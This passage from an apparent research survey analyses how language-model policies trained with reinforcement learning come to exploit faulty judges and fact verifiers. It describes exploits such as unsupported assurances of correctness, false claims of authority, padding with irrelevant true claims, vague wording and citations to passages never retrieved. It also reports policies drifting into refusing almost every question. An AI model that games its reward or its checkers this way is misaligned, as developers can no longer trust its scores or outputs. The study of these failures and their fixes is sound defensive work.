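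None of the training runs described here used a fact verifier. The judge scored answers using a reference, a rubric or its own assessment, and no retriever searched for evidence that could contradict a false statement. The runs show that policies can discover judge errors unprompted, including errors triggered by plausible answers, but they do not show whether a policy would learn to use vague wording, misleading search queries or invented references against a verifier that checks its claims one by one.

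## What determines which verifier errors reinforcement learning exploits

A policy does not exploit every error its verifier makes. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, training collapsed with the more accurate, further-trained grader but not with the original DeepSeek grader, although the original also accepted many manipulated answers when tested directly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) start from this puzzle in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* and argue that an error can affect training only if the policy already writes the triggering wording often enough to be rewarded for it. How much each reward affects training then depends on the scores of the other answers to the same question.

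### The effect of one wrong reward

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the usual formula for an answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it or, if negative, discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \varepsilon}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

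Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a hard question, and the verifier rejects 15 and wrongly accepts one. The mean reward is 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9, while each of the others has about −0.26. (With the sample standard deviation, which some software uses, the advantages are 3.75 and −0.25.) Training therefore strongly reinforces the false answer and mildly discourages the other 15, including any honest attempts that came close.

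The same false answer would be reinforced much less on an easy question. If the verifier accepted eight of the 16 answers, each accepted answer would have an advantage of 1. If it accepted 15, each would have an advantage of only 0.26, and if it accepted all 16, the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. An exploit is therefore reinforced most on questions the policy can rarely answer correctly.

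### How many wrong rewards a policy collects

A large advantage has no effect if the policy never writes the exploit. Lyu and colleagues estimate how many times per training step an exploit will earn a reward, and call this its exposure:

$$E = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of answers per step, *p̂* is the share of the policy's answers that use the exploit before training, and FPR (false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts those answers. Their training runs use 32 questions per step with eight answers each, so *N* is 256. If 4% of the answers use an exploit and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.10, or about one rewarded exploit per step.

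Reinforcement learning exploits a verifier error only if the judge accepts the misleading wording and the policy produces that wording often enough to be rewarded for it. If the policy writes a phrase once in a million answers, training will almost never reward it, even if the judge accepts it every time. A phrase that the policy uses constantly is also harmless if it never leads the judge to accept a false claim.

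### Predicting the first exploit

To test the estimate, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They considered 14 families of exploits that had fooled judges in earlier studies, including stray symbols, gibberish, openings with no solution, unsupported assurances that the answer is correct, and text that imitates an instruction or a verdict.

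Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 exploit families, so exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all of them. The researchers therefore planted exploits before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with exploits, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every family received every dose.

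In an audit before training, the researchers gave each judge one example from every family as the answer to each of 471 problems and recorded how often it accepted them. They also drew 4,000 answers from each fine-tuned policy, on problems of similar difficulty, and counted how often each family appeared. They then ran reinforcement learning for 300 steps, using seven judges in all. A family counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers from that family had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

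Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 runs with planted exploits and in none of the three without them. In all 12, the family with the highest exposure took over first. The judge accepted that family more often than any other in only six of the 12 runs, and the policy wrote it more often than any other in only two.

The researchers also scored how well each measure separated exploited families from unexploited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 24 runs in their main comparison, exposure scored 0.974, the judge's acceptance rate 0.937 and the policy's frequency 0.847. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help separate them. The acceptance rate alone was a good guide to which families were dangerous, and exposure mainly helped to identify which of those the policy would exploit.

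These results partly explain the puzzle about the DeepSeek grader. The further-trained version accepted two of the main exploits on 63% and 61% of problems, while the version as released accepted them on 13% and 37%. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate judge in only one run.

In six further runs, the two factors favored different exploits. In one run, 2.1% of the policy's answers falsely claimed authority for a result, and the judge accepted these 61% of the time. Another 0.6% asserted that the answer was correct without showing any work, and the judge accepted these 90% of the time. The exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, and the claim of authority took over first, at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take over first in all six runs, although the researchers had planted only two exploits in each, at 3% to 3.8%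 of the fine-tuning examples.

Exposure also gave a rough prediction of the timing. The line that the researchers fitted to the first takeovers can be rearranged as

$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}}$$

where *t* is the training step at which exploitation begins. An exposure of 3.3 gives about step 82, though the takeover actually came somewhat earlier. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took over, but that limit probably depends on the length of the runs. If the formula holds outside the range tested, an exposure of one would lead to a takeover at around step 280, and an exposure of 0.3 at around step 970. At the untrained policy's natural rate, below 0.03, it would take roughly 10,000 steps.

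### When an exploit has to beat honest answers

All 12 takeovers happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to these problems and about two-thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

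This suggests a refinement of the exposure estimate. Training reinforces a wording on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. If *q₀* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts at the start, the refined score is

$$S = \hat{p}\,\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

In one run, the researchers blocked the exploit that had taken over in an earlier run and used exposure to predict its successor. The predicted exploit had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the 26% for ordinary answers, and it never spread. In three other runs with one exploit blocked, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take over first. In one of these, the blocked exploit had again taken over in an earlier run, and the exploit with the second-highest exposure replaced it. In the other two, the researchers blocked the exploit that the judge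 accepted most often, and the exploit that had taken over earlier did so again.

The condition also explains why another exploit can replace the first one to spread. Once most answers use the first exploit, nearly all of them earn the same reward, so training reinforces it little further. If the policy still occasionally writes another exploit that the judge accepts even more often, that exploit can then take over. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted exploits.

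Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on one type of problem, and their audit covers only previously listed exploits. Because they planted those exploits, the runs show which of several available exploits training amplifies first, but not unprompted discovery. Newer judges also differ widely. One 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a single symbol as the answer to 84.7% of the problems, while another, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each of the 14 examples on at most 1.5%.

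Other features of a training run can also change when cheating takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which small Qwen3 models learned to cheat on programming tests. Policies that cheated more before training did not necessarily become habitual cheats sooner. Cheating took over earlier when the policy wrote more answers per problem, since rare exploits then had more chances to appear. It also tended to take over earlier when easy problems came first, perhaps because honest attempts at the hard problems that came last earned little reward compared with cheating. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted when cheating would dominate in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%, because runs with the same training setup varied so much.

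### Random errors and errors tied to a wording

The exposure estimate treats errors as attached to a recognisable pattern. If a verifier's errors were random instead, no choice of wording would make a false answer more likely to pass. Gupta and Joshi express the average reward under random errors as

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where *r\** is the reward the answer deserves (1 or 0), *ρ⁺* is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, and *ρ⁻* is the rate at which it rejects right ones. Suppose these rates are 20% and 10%. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *ρ⁺*. The policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. The direction reverses only if the two error rates add up to more than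 100%.

Experiments mostly support this. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the verifier reversed its rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But random errors can also do lasting damage. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, and in another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points.

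If a verifier's errors depend on wording, the policy can change how often they occur by changing what it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They altered a perfect verifier so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but stopped improving. When the word was "python", the policy began to write code and make up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier.

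The difference came from the behaviour that accompanies each word. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantages that answers containing a phrase *t* would have under a perfect verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

*Sₜ* is the set of answers containing the phrase, and *A\** is the advantage based on true correctness. The average of *A\** over *Sₜ* is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than the others. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. When a phrase was common at first and went with worse answers, rewarding it made the policy collapse. When a common phrase went with better answers, rewarding it mostly stopped the policy's progress. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear before they could do harm.

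A verifier with fewer errors could do more damage. In another test, the verifier accepted any number close enough to the right one, and the policy stopped improving. When the researchers made it accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, about half as many wrong numbers qualified, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to err in that direction.

Wrongful rejections had a milder effect. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task.

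### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how accepted errors can crowd out correct answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, as they assume, the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but correct answers have fallen from 40% to 36% of the total. In general this happens when

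$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Errors that the verifier accepts contribute to training in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Training can also favour errors indirectly, because changes that make correct answers more likely may increase the likelihood of convincing wrong answers even more. For example, an encyclopedic tone might help both true and false claims pass the verifier. This indirect effect can also slow the growth of errors.

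Detecting false answers that the verifier accepts requires outside information about which answers are correct. If a policy received exactly the same verdicts in two worlds, one where every accepted answer was true and one where some were false, the training records would be identical. A monitor that relied only on those records could not distinguish the two worlds. The paper's theory assumes a fixed verifier and idealised training without sampling noise, but its experiments include a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell.

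Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured such a gap exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules would allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and a program can compute which ones the decision depends on. The true score, from 0 to 1, is high when an explanation cites those features and no others. They trained the model for 150 steps against this exact score and against seven types of degraded verifier.

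The table shows results for five of the verifiers. "Wrong preference" is how often a verifier favours the worse of two explanations, measured before training. The model's true score started at 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

| What the verifier does | Wrong preference | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores explanations exactly | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores unnecessary features if the cited ones are sufficient | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
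| Checks only whether the explanation includes the real reasons | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows did not penalize irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. On requests governed by rules the model had not seen in training, the second verifier scored the padded explanations at 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The model trained on decisions alone did not pad. Nearly all its answers had the right decision and earned the same reward, so it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

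Random misreading did about as much harm as the errors the model could exploit, which limits the claim that random errors only slow learning. But the noise was heavy, since misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations. At a 5% rate, the true score reached 0.821. A verifier with slightly outdated rules did almost no harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

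Across all the degraded verifiers, those that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage per wrong preference as those that underrated them. Ten runs repeated the test of the second verifier with different software and models. All had lower true scores than runs with the exact verifier, but the damage was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

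### Whether exploits are inherited or amplified

Training against a faulty verifier does not always make its errors more common. The clearest evidence comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which set its questions and success criteria in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy received rewards based on the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other received rewards based on about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each training setup ran for 400 steps with five random seeds.

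The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but this hardly affected what the models learned. The model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, and the experiment rules out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

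The errors also seemed to predate training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often they passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This rate predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On most of the tasks examined more closely, untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs as the trained ones, at similar or higher rates among accepted programs. Training thus rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model new ones. Two other model families gave similar results.

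Zhang inspected all 2,821 of the first model's programs that were rewarded but failed stricter tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the rest failed because the stricter tests were faulty or unreasonable. The models were small, so the result does not rule out growth in larger ones.

Cheating did grow in other programming experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which models could rewrite the test that graded them. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without these examples also learned to cheat.

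Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that whether reinforcement learning exploits a verifier error depends on how many questions share that error. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had a different wrong answer, and in others many or all of the problems shared the same one. The verifier's overall error rate was the same in every run.

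The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others. Training on problems where the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer raises that answer's probability on all problems, and training on problems where the verifier rejects it lowers that probability. Under GRPO, wrong answers accepted on only one problem became rarer than before training, while a wrong answer accepted on all 64 became far more common. Wrong answers began to become more common instead of rarer when about 27% of the problems shared the error. In runs with a different training method, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems sharing an error no longer made a difference.

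A wrong answer spreads, roughly, when the share of problems where it passes exceeds the network's overall pass rate. This share gives more weight to problems where the network already tends to give that answer. Similarly, in the judge experiments, an exploit spread only if the judge accepted it more often than ordinary answers. Both conditions become harder to meet as the policy improves, because its honest answers pass more often.

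Which errors a developer fixes may therefore matter more than how many. In one test, the researchers removed either the wrong answer that all the problems shared or the same number of scattered wrong answers. Removing the shared error left the network 8 points more accurate after training, and 38 points at a higher learning rate.

This could reconcile the programming results. Each weak test in Zhang's experiment accepted mistakes specific to one task, while rewriting the test works on every task. But Li and colleagues did not measure this in real language models, and their explanation does not fully fit Zhang's results, in which the errors held steady instead of becoming rarer. Amplification in the toy network also depended on the training settings, and with the default settings even the fully shared error grew in only some runs.

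Models may also differ in how readily they apply one trick to many tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit produced less cheating under reinforcement learning than the developers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in fine-tuning experiments.

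### Checking some answers with a stronger verifier

A verifier's own verdicts cannot reveal the errors it accepts, so a developer could pay for a better check on some of the answers. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of these checks. Its method starts with the groups that have the fewest accepted answers, because an undetected exploit has the largest advantage there.

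Developers also need to penalize the exploits they catch. If the developer changes the exploit's reward from one to zero in the earlier group of 16, all the answers score zero and the group provides no training signal. If the reward becomes −1, every advantage in the group reverses, so the exploit gets −3.9 and the others get 0.26. When passing earns *a* and failing earns *b*, a reward of 2*b* − *a* for the exploit produces this reversal.

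The researchers tested this on programming tasks, using the full test suite as the stronger check and starting from a 4-billion-parameter model that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers. With a budget to check a third of the accepted answers, their method nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking randomly chosen groups with the same penalty left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training, and used about twice as many checks because there was more to check. Without the larger penalty, choosing the groups with the fewest accepted answers was no better than choosing at random.

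Occasional use of a trustworthy verifier can also help. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier for one step in every ten, which restored most of the progress lost when the policy had stopped improving but not collapsed. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded word but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

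In fact-checking, the stronger verifier might be a person or a more thorough search. It would first check any answer that was the only one accepted for a difficult question. The method requires the stronger verifier to be reliable, but a second language model might accept the same vague claim or invented reference as the first.

### Vague, overlapping and confident wording

None of these experiments used a verifier that searches for evidence about claims, so applying their results to fact verifiers is an inference. The results suggest that some wordings that fool fact verifiers are much more likely to spread in training than others.

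Vague wording meets most of the conditions. Language models already write phrases such as "in the 2000s", and such wording works on many questions. In the experiment by Leite and colleagues, RoBERTa accepted 38% of vaguely worded false claims even when given gold evidence. If 5% of a policy's answers were false and vague, the exposure with 256 answers per step would be 256 × 0.05 × 0.38, or about 4.9, well above the lowest exposure that led to a takeover in the judge experiments.

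Whether vagueness spreads would also depend on how well plain answers do. Suppose the verifier judges plain claims perfectly, accepts 38% of vague false claims and rejects 39% of vague true ones. The last figure is the average for all 15 persuasion techniques, because the paper gives none for vagueness alone. If *c* is the share of questions on which the policy's answer is true, vague wording earns more than plain wording when

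$$0.61c + 0.38(1-c) > c$$

which is the case when *c* is below about 49%. On those assumptions, training would favour vague wording on questions the policy usually gets wrong and plain wording on questions it usually gets right.

Rewording that misdirects a search seems less likely to spread. Replacing a film's title with a description helps only if another page then outranks the right one, which varies by claim. Each success would resemble the task-specific mistakes that Zhang's weak tests accepted. A more general rewording, such as leaving out names, could spread if it made many searches fail and the verifier tended to accept claims when its search failed.

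False claims that share most of their words with the evidence probably predate reinforcement learning. A policy that has learned from encyclopedic text will often get a film's title and lead actor right but its year wrong. An entailment verifier that relies on shared words may accept such a claim, but the policy would have written it without being rewarded for it. Training could still encourage the policy to surround uncertain details with accurate ones if this made a verifier accept the whole sentence more often.

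A confident tone is already so common that it would seldom distinguish one answer from the others in its group. Training would be more likely to remove expressions of doubt, which some judges penalise heavily. Invented references are probably rarer at first, but inventing them could fool the verifier on many questions.

A developer could test these guesses before training by adapting the audit that Lyu and colleagues used. The developer would sample several thousand answers to questions with known answers, sort the false ones by wording, and run all the samples through the complete verifier, including its search. The first wordings to fix would be those that the policy already uses and that pass more often than its other answers to the same questions. In the mathematics experiments, 4,000 sampled answers were enough to find every listed exploit that could take over within 300 steps. The audit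 would miss a wording that nobody had thought to look for.

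## What policies learn under claim-checking rewards

Several groups have now trained policies against verifiers that search for evidence. In most of the exploits they report, the policies raised their scores by adding true but irrelevant claims or by claiming very little, and the verifier made no error.

### Two ways to turn verdicts into a reward

One kind of reward depends on the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, define it as

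$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

*T* is the number of claims the verifier extracts from the answer, and *F* is the number it finds support for. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. The term with *λ* rewards detail. *J* is meant to keep answers relevant, and it is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The main version sets *λ* to 0 and *μ* to 0.1, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

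The other kind is all-or-nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, published in October 2025, compare the whole answer *y* to a question *x* with a set of retrieved passages *C*:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if nothing in } C \text{ contradicts } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The verifier's instructions state that information missing from the passages still earns a 1, as long as nothing contradicts it. The two rewards therefore treat the same content very differently:

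| What the answer contains | Claim-share reward | Contradiction reward |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the evidence contradicts | Lowers the share | The whole answer scores 0 |
| A claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts | Lowers the share just as much | No effect |
| A vague but true claim | Raises the share as much as a precise one, if the verifier finds support | No effect |
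| No claims, or "I don't know" | 0, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it | 1 |

Suppose the verifier finds support for six of an answer's ten claims, a share of 0.6. If the policy adds ten supported but irrelevant claims, the share rises to 16 out of 20, or 0.8, although the answer still contains the same four unsupported claims. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the score rises from 6/11 to 16/21, a gain of about 0.22. Losing the judge's approval lowers the reward by only 0.1, so the padded answer still earns a higher reward.

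More generally, if a new claim has probability *p* of being supported, adding it raises the share term on average when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{which is the case when}\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

Well-known general facts are therefore always worth adding. A doubtful claim is worth adding only if the rest of the answer scores badly.

Under the contradiction reward, an extra claim can never raise the score. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and an answer with 20 passes 36% of the time. A policy can pass more often by leaving claims out or by making them too vague to contradict, such as giving the release date of *Reign Over Me* as "in the 2000s". An invented reference could also pass, since a search would probably find nothing that contradicts it. These loopholes follow from the definition of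 the reward, but policies may or may not learn to exploit them in training.

### Training on the share of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own best-supported answers to 3,000 prompts, then applied a variant of GRPO on about 4,000 more. Their verifier was a fast version of VeriScore, a public program that extracts claims, searches Google for each one and has a language model compare the claim with the results. They tested the trained policies on six benchmarks of long factual answers. The table gives averages for different versions of the reward. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

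| Reward used in training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance (main version) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
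| All three, ten times that weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The policy with the largest share of supported claims did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a policy replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

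The policy found this strategy without anyone suggesting or planting it, against a verifier that searches the web. But the verifier correctly accepted the added claims. The relevance term largely solved the problem in the main version, though some of it returned when detail carried more weight. GPT-4o's preference is an indirect measure of relevance, and no people checked the answers. The initial fine-tuning alone raised the share of supported claims to 55.9%, so reinforcement learning accounts for only about half of the main version's gain.

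For comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the share of supported claims as the reward, apparently without a relevance term. Besides adding irrelevant facts, the policy exploited this reward in a second way, by replacing informative details with broad, trivially true statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers for general quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. So vague wording, which did the most damage in the persuasion experiments, can also arise in training. However, the paper gives only examples of the vagueness, not a measurement, and the vague statements it describes were true.

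### Training to avoid contradictions

For the contradiction reward, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on questions that people had put to chatbots. Before training, they searched Google using a reference answer to each question and saved up to ten web pages. During training, BM25 picked eight passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B checked the policy's answer against them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

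| Measure | Original model | Claim-share reward | Contradiction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect short answers, with "I don't know" allowed | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short factual questions, the policy answered "I don't know" 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers required it to guess, it did as well as the original model, so the training hadn't erased the answers.

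These results also partly test the loophole for unsupported claims. The training verifier accepted any claim that the passages did not contradict, but the final evaluation counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. The number of incorrect claims per biography fell from about 21 to 5, which would not have happened if the policy had merely replaced contradicted claims with unsupported ones. The evaluation could still have rewarded vagueness, and the researchers did not measure how specific the remaining correct claims were.

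The contradiction reward produced one clear exploit. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, the policy wrote answers too short to be useful. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training whenever a policy lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which may have kept other exploits from developing.

They also tried three variations of the reward. The first turned the share of supported claims into a pass or fail with a cut-off of 0.5, but the reward remained sensitive to style and the quality of the policy's answers fell. The second was the share of claims that the passages did not contradict, and it led the policy to make true but less relevant statements. The third was the same verifier's rating of the answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

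The rating experiment comes closest to showing that a policy can learn to sway a fact-checking judge through wording, because its judge could check claims against retrieved passages. Such an exploit is also easier with a raw rating than with a yes-or-no verdict. But the paper does not identify the styles or report whether they helped false claims pass.

### Smaller gains in later comparisons

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) trained four models with both rewards and tested them on five benchmarks. Its score, out of 100, combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, capped at a target for each benchmark.

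| Starting model | Original | Claim-share reward | Contradiction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models, but both helped Llama considerably. Scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. Luo and colleagues proposed a method in which the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and keeps unreliable material out of the answer. This method scored higher than both rewards on all four models, with scores ranging from 63.2 to 73.1. Luo and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than the two they compared it with. Their score also ignores relevance, so it cannot detect answers padded with irrelevant claims.

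Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, reran five published training methods. They first followed each original setup as closely as they could:

| Method | What training favours | What the rerun found |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with a larger share of supported claims | Better factuality than standard training, but judges preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time (51.2% published) |
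| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with good factuality scores | The released model improved by 2.7 points, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for refusing | Training as described worked without mass refusals, but other settings led to almost total refusal |
| FactGRPO | The claim-share reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | The share of supported claims rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two benchmarks (21.2 and 19.5 published) |
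| FAITH | Short answers suited to what the model seems to know | An average gain of 0.33 points (1.20 published), and almost no refusals |

No rerun fully matched the published results. The FactGRPO rerun was a weak test, though, because it used about a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights.

The researchers then used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran the same tests. Only two improvements over the original model were statistically significant. One came from FAITH's extremely short answers. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1, on biographies with irrelevant claims removed. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers changed the target number of claims.

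### Padding, refusals and one-word answers

In the FactGRPO rerun, biographies with more irrelevant but supported claims earned higher rewards. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy responded that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The verifier marked nearly all of these claims as supported, so the share term was 0.93. This run left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it produced much the same behavior because the term contributed so little to the reward.

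However, the rerun doesn't show that training made padding more common. Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant supported claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. The true rates are probably lower, because two people checked a sample and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels. The verifier also credited repetition, counting near-identical statements that a woman was a "community leader" as separate supported claims.

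KnowRL shows how credit for refusing can distort a policy. Its main reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

Answering has a lower expected reward than refusing unless *p* is above two-thirds. In four runs that used a higher learning rate or skipped the initial fine-tuning, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. With the initial fine-tuning and a lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%, so the reward alone did not determine the outcome.

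The released KnowRL model reproduced its published gain on short factual questions, with accuracy rising from 2.00% to 5.71%, but accuracy here excludes refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Of 500 questions, the original model answered nine correctly and the trained model answered two.

FAITH's average biography shrank from 274 words to three. These answers contained few claims, and FAITH had the highest share of supported claims on that benchmark, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model. The answers were already three words long after the initial fine-tuning on short reference answers, so the model did not learn this exploit through reinforcement learning.

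An answer's format can also distort its reward. When the researchers scored every method's answers with every reward, FactGRPO's reward was higher for its own policy only because the other policies' answers failed its format check. A higher reward in such a comparison doesn't show that an answer is more accurate.

### Citing sources the policy never retrieved

A policy can change an answer's citations, which are part of its wording, without changing the facts the answer asserts. In *HERALD* (August 2026), Liu, Cui and colleagues tested a reward for AI agents that search a collection and cite passages from it. The reward combines answer correctness and evidence quality with several penalties. They replaced a citation in saved answers with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved, then checked whether the score fell.

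On 593 questions, the first replacement tried left the score unchanged or higher 4.3% of the time, and the best of up to eight did so 6.7% of the time. An extra penalty of 1.2 for citing an unretrieved passage reduced both rates to zero, although with this many questions the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

Adding further penalties made the reward easier to exploit again, and the best replacement succeeded 3.4% of the time. In one case, the replacement raised the original reward by 0.81 but lowered the reward with the extra penalty by 0.39. Under the larger set of penalties, it raised the reward by 0.41 because the new citation avoided a different penalty worth 0.8.

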